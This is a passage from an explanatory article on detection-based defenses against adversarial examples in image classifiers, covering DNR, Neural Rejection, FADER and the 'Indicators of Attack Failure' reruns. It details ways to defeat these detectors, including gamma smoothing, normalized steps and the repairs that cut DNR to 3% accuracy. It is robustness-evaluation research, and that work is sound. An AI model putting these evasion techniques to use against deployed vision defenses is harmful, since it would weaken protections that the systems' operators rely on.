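This is almost the formula for an SVM, but the designer fixes the number of reference points rᵢ in advance. Training adjusts their positions along with the weights wᵢ and the widths γᵢ, so the points need not be real training examples and each can cover a region of a different size. In a toy problem with three classes in two dimensions, three such points replaced the 34 used by an SVM.

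The group's measurements show how much this saved. Each cell gives the SVM version first and the FADER version second.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored points, Neural Rejection | 736 → 10 | 5,257 → 100 | 4,103 → 50 |
| Stored points, DNR | 14,567 → 560 | 25,555 → 1,000 | 18,957 → 550 |
| Seconds per 5,000 images, Neural Rejection | 0.67 → 0.57 | 2.58 → 1.26 | 20.5 → 15.8 |
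| Seconds per 5,000 images, DNR | 5.28 → 2.05 | 16.9 → 4.89 | 73.3 → 50.1 |

The DNR counts here sum over all four classifiers. The group's own totals for MNIST and ImageNet10 are lower because they exclude some of the classifiers.

FADER cut the number of stored points by a factor of up to 82, but the largest speedup was 3.46 times. With Neural Rejection, the network itself takes most of the remaining time. On CIFAR-10, the network takes 1.21 seconds, while FADER reduced the defense's share from 1.36 seconds to 0.05. With DNR on CIFAR-10, FADER cut the number of stored points by a factor of 26, but the defense's share fell only from 15.7 seconds to 3.7. Work that doesn't depend on the number of stored points must take up much of those 3.7 seconds. It may include moving the features of several layers between processors, since the group ran the networks on a graphics card and the detectors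 on an ordinary processor.

The original DNR took about 5 to 14 times as long as the network alone, and the FADER version still took 3 to 4 times as long. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* had rated DNR as adding no delay, on the grounds that such detectors can work in parallel with the network. It rated the training as highly complex, however, and therefore left DNR out of its tests on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. FADER's memory savings were more useful for small devices. On CIFAR-10, the stored points took up 311 megabytes in DNR and 22 in the FADER version.

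Crecchi and colleagues reported that these savings did not reduce accuracy, with or without an attack. But in the group's later tests under the line-search attack, switching DNR to RBF networks lowered its accuracy from 71% to 62% on MNIST and from 53% to 45% on CIFAR-10, though it stayed at 55% on ImageNet10. Standard PGD reduced the FADER version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40%, two points above the undefended network, but left the original DNR at 95%. The RBF networks may be a weaker defense, or they may be easier for a gradient attack to search, in which case the original DNR scored higher partly because the attacks got stuck.

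## How the defenses held up under stronger attacks, 2020–2026

Standard PGD had made DNR seem almost impossible to evade on two datasets where the line search did far better. Crecchi and colleagues had already explained in 2020 that their attacks on DNR often failed because they got stuck inside the rejection region, where the gradient is close to zero.

### Flat regions and two ways across them

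An RBF score falls with the distance d from a stored point as exp(−γd²), so the size of its slope is 2γd·exp(−γd²). At d = 5, the slope depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Score at d = 5 | Slope at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

With γ = 1, an attack that multiplies the gradient by a step size of 0.3 moves the input by only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The slope is about 600 million times as steep with γ = 0.1.

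Crecchi and colleagues used this fact in a technique they called gamma smoothing. The attacker makes a copy of DNR with a smaller γ, computes gradients on the copy, and uses them to alter the image. The altered image must then fool the real DNR. If γ is too small, the score becomes nearly flat again. The slope is steepest at γ = 1/d², which is 0.04 in this example.

An attacker can also cross a nearly flat region by normalizing the steps, which means keeping the gradient's direction but ignoring its size, so every step has full length however shallow the slope. This fails when the gradient is too small for the computer to represent. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, exp(−γd²) rounds to zero once γd² exceeds about 104. The attacker then has no gradient direction to follow, but gamma smoothing can still provide one.

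Sotgiu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), gives settings for DNR that suggest where the flat regions come from. The layer SVMs have a γ between 0.0001 and 0.01, while the combiner has a γ of 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on ImageNet10. The line search beat standard PGD by a wide margin on the first two datasets but by only 3 points on ImageNet10, as one would expect if the combiner were the main obstacle. The networks and images also differed, so this is only a hint.

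Normalized steps alone were not enough. The standard PGD in that comparison already used them, but a fixed-length step can still be too short to escape a region where the attack is stuck.

### Neural Rejection against five attacks

In a 2021 study, Stefano Melacci, Biggio, Sotgiu and others compared Neural Rejection, the single-layer defense from 2017, with their own method, which used logical rules to detect altered images. One rule was that an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird. The classifier predicted such attributes along with the species, and the system rejected an image if the predictions broke the rules too badly.

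The method calculates how much the classifier's scores violate each rule. If the classifier gives "flies" a score of 0.9, "lays eggs" 0.9 and "bird" 0.1, the violation is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.73. If "bird" scores 0.9 instead, the violation drops to 0.08. The method then averages the violations over all rules, weighted by importance, and compares the result with a threshold.

The team tested both kinds of rejection on ANIMALS, a set of 8,287 photographs, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They used five attacks:

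- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible.
- APGD-T is similar but aims at each wrong class in turn.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square uses only the classifier's scores, without gradients.
- MKA, the team's own attack, can also take the logical rules into account.

Sotgiu reports the accuracies below for a fine-tuned network, with ℓ2 limits of 0.5 on ANIMALS and 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Rejecting an altered image again counts as correct.

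| Attack | ANIMALS, no defense | ANIMALS, Neural Rejection | CIFAR-100, no defense | CIFAR-100, Neural Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.6% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| MKA | 25.6% | 37.3% | 29.0% | 36.5% |
| APGD-CE | 21.9% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 35.3% |
| APGD-T | 12.9% | 87.3% | 26.0% | 30.4% |
| FAB-T | 20.0% | 97.0% | 26.7% | 50.9% |
| Square | 96.3% | 99.6% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

On ANIMALS, Neural Rejection seems nearly perfect against FAB-T and weak against APGD-CE, although the two attacks do about equally well against the undefended network. The results differ because the attacks stop at different points. Suppose class A has a stored point at 0 and class B has one at 4, with γ = 1 and a rejection threshold of 0.5. The boundary between the classes is at 2. An attack that starts from A and stops at 2.1 has crossed the boundary, but B's score is 0.03, so the classifier rejects the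 input. If the attack continues to 3.5, B's score rises to 0.78 and the classifier accepts the wrong label. FAB-T is designed to stop soon after crossing the boundary, so its failure is weak evidence that the defense is secure.

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best. When each model is scored by its lowest accuracy across the attacks tested, Neural Rejection raised accuracy from 12.9% to 37.3% on ANIMALS and from 26.0% to 30.4% on CIFAR-100. These figures are still optimistic, because an attacker could also choose the best attack for each image.

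Rejection based on the logical rules did about as well by the same measure, with 36.8% on ANIMALS and 31.1% on CIFAR-100. Also training the network to follow the rules raised these figures to 60.7% and 37.6%. However, false rejections increased too, so accuracy on unaltered ANIMALS images was about 93%, compared with 98.6% for Neural Rejection.

### Six signs of a failed attack

Biggio and Sotgiu returned to DNR in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022. Their coauthors included Maura Pintor and Nicholas Carlini, one of the two researchers who had bypassed ten detectors in 2017. The team wanted a way to debug attacks, so they described six ways a gradient attack can fail and gave a test and a suggested fix for each.

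| Failure | Test | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Replace the troublesome component with an approximation |
| Noisy gradient | The attack's objective changes by 10% or more on average at random points nearby | Average over many nearby points |
| Discarded success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image | Return the best image found |
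| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The image fools a substitute but not the defended system | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the attack's objective |

In the last test, the attacker can change the image without limit, and could even replace it with one from another class, so an adversarial example must exist. If the attack does not find one, the attack is faulty. Discarding successful adversarial examples was a common error, which the team found in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries.

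They then reran the evaluations of seven published defenses, including DNR. For DNR they used 100 CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels out of 255, and 50 steps of PGD without normalization. DNR kept 75% accuracy, but two tests showed that the attack was failing. The attack was unfinished on all 100 images, and when they removed the ℓ∞ limit for ten images, it failed on all ten.

When the team gave the attack more steps and changed it to avoid the rejection region, DNR's accuracy fell to 3%. Accuracy fell similarly for TWS, another detector, which checks how much the classifier's decision changes around an image.

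| Attack | TWS | DNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original style | 77% | 75% |
| APGD-DLR | 68% | 20% |
| APGD-CE | 3% | 2% |
| Repaired by the team | 1% | 3% |

For comparison, an undefended network scored 0% under PGD, and a network defended by adversarial training (training on altered images), the best-known alternative, scored 48%. At this limit, DNR's score was therefore much closer to the undefended network's.

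APGD-DLR did worse than APGD-CE because it measures progress by dividing the gap between the scores of the true class and its strongest rival by another gap between the classifier's scores. Far from the training data, an RBF SVM gives almost the same score to every class, so the attack divides one tiny number by another. APGD-T normally uses a similar ratio, which may explain why it was the strongest attack on the undefended ANIMALS network but did poorly against Neural Rejection. A standard attack can therefore give a misleading result, and TWS would still have looked fairly robust if tested with APGD-DLR alone.

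### What the fall from 75% to 3% measured

The 75% figure does not come from the original DNR study, which used ℓ2 limits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so changing each one by 8 levels out of 255 gives an ℓ2 change of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.7. That is close to the original study's maximum of 2, and its curves had already shown DNR failing under large changes.

The rerun also seems to have used a weaker attack than the original study did. The original study's line search had cut DNR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53% at an ℓ2 limit equivalent to less than one level per color value, so an equally good attack that could change each value by up to 8 levels should have cut it well below 75%. *Indicators of Attack Failure* says the rerun followed the original evaluation but mentions only PGD without normalized steps. The fall to 3% is strong evidence that DNR fails at this limit, but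 it exaggerates how wrong the published results were.

It is harder to say which repair mattered, but a better search is the more likely cause. *Indicators of Attack Failure* describes the new attack as one that avoids minimizing the score of the rejection class. In DNR's original design, however, that score is the constant θ, which no change to the image can affect, and the original attack had already left it out of the objective. For TWS, the team counted normalized steps as part of the same kind of repair, and they blamed DNR's original result on the lack of such steps. APGD-CE, a general-purpose attack that adjusts its own step size, got DNR down to 2%.

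Still, the normalized PGD in Sotgiu's thesis had failed against DNR at a much smaller limit. More steps, full-length steps and a larger limit may all have contributed, but the team did not test them separately.

With only 100 images tested, the true rate behind the 3% result could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%, so the test cannot show whether DNR is slightly better than no defense. The undefended network was also a different type from the one inside DNR. These uncertainties are small compared with the 45-point gap to the adversarially trained network.

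The dead-end test does not always predict a collapse. It also gave a warning for all six robust image classifiers that the team took from recent work. Five of them had accuracies between 47% and 65% under the two APGD attacks, and the unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten images for each. The sixth was CCAT, the reject-option defense that Chen and colleagues later criticized for rejecting barely altered images. It kept 90% accuracy, but the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, as it had with DNR. The team concluded that such results were unreliable, though they did not build a better attack on these six classifiers. They also warned that an evaluation can pass every test and still miss a stronger attack.

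### Attackers who do not know about the defense

Sotgiu defended his thesis in February 2023, a few months after the NeurIPS paper. The thesis lists that paper among his other work and does not include the 3% result. Sotgiu concludes that his methods help detect adversarial examples, "especially when the attacker does not know the underlying detection system." He states that an attacker with full knowledge can fool all of his methods, and that they help against such attackers only when the changes are small. He argues that, in practice, attackers usually do not know that a defense is present or how it works.

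The ANIMALS tests support part of this claim. The team also generated attacks on a separate network of the same type, trained on different data, then tested the altered images on the defended one. Under APGD-CE, the undefended network kept 47.2% accuracy, while Neural Rejection kept 79.2%, compared with its 38.3% when the attacker had direct access. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was smaller, with 54.2% for Neural Rejection and 49.1% for the undefended network.

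Crecchi and colleagues found that on MNIST, when the attacker did not know about the defense, the accuracy of Neural Rejection and DNR rose again at the largest perturbation sizes. The attack had pushed the images past the wrong class's training data and into a region beyond it with no training data.

But keeping the defense secret did not always help DNR, which missed most altered CIFAR-10 images in the 2021 comparison of eight detectors. The attackers there knew the network, whereas the ANIMALS attackers had to work from a substitute, a greater handicap. So secrecy seems to help only if the attacker also lacks the underlying network, and many image systems are built on networks that anyone can download. Sotgiu himself says that how hard it would be for a real attacker to work out the defense is an open question.

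### Why detection is not much easier

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. Tramèr, who had shown that a robust detector implies a robust classifier at half the perturbation size, also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector that works up to ε:

1. The classifier labels the incoming image.
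2. The detector searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the classifier labels differently.
3. If it finds one, it rejects the incoming image. Otherwise, it accepts the label.

Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a cat by ε and the detector accepts it as a dog. The classifier must then label everything within ε/2 of the altered picture "dog". But the point halfway between the two pictures is also within ε/2 of the original, and a classifier that is robust on the original must label that point "cat". The classifier cannot give the same point both labels, so the attack is impossible.

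Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. A reject option therefore lets a defense withstand perturbations at most about twice as large. The best CIFAR-10 classifier he cited had about 79% robust accuracy at 4 levels, which implies that a detector could have at least 79% at 8 levels, where DNR kept 3%. That detector would be far too slow to use, and it would also reject unaltered images on which the classifier was not robust.

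Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing would make robust classification easy. If it did, being able to turn a good detector into a slow robust classifier would be unsurprising. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computing. The classifier he builds from a detector also needs no more training data than that detector and does all its extra computation after training.

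Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the proof closely, although Tramèr considers them a weaker test because extra computing plausibly does help to certify robustness.

| Guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Classifier | Detector at twice the perturbation size |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier at 4 levels, detector at 8 | 39% | 37% |
| Classifier at 8 levels, detector at 16 | 33% | 32% |

The proof covers only changes whose size behaves like a distance. A sticker's size does not behave this way when it is measured by the number of neighboring pixels the sticker covers, so the proof does not show whether rejection could help against attacks like the one simulated on the iCub's detergent bottle.

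For attacks within a fixed distance, however, a large improvement in detection would also be a large improvement in classification. Sotgiu proposes combining his detectors with adversarial training, so that the underlying network also becomes harder to fool.
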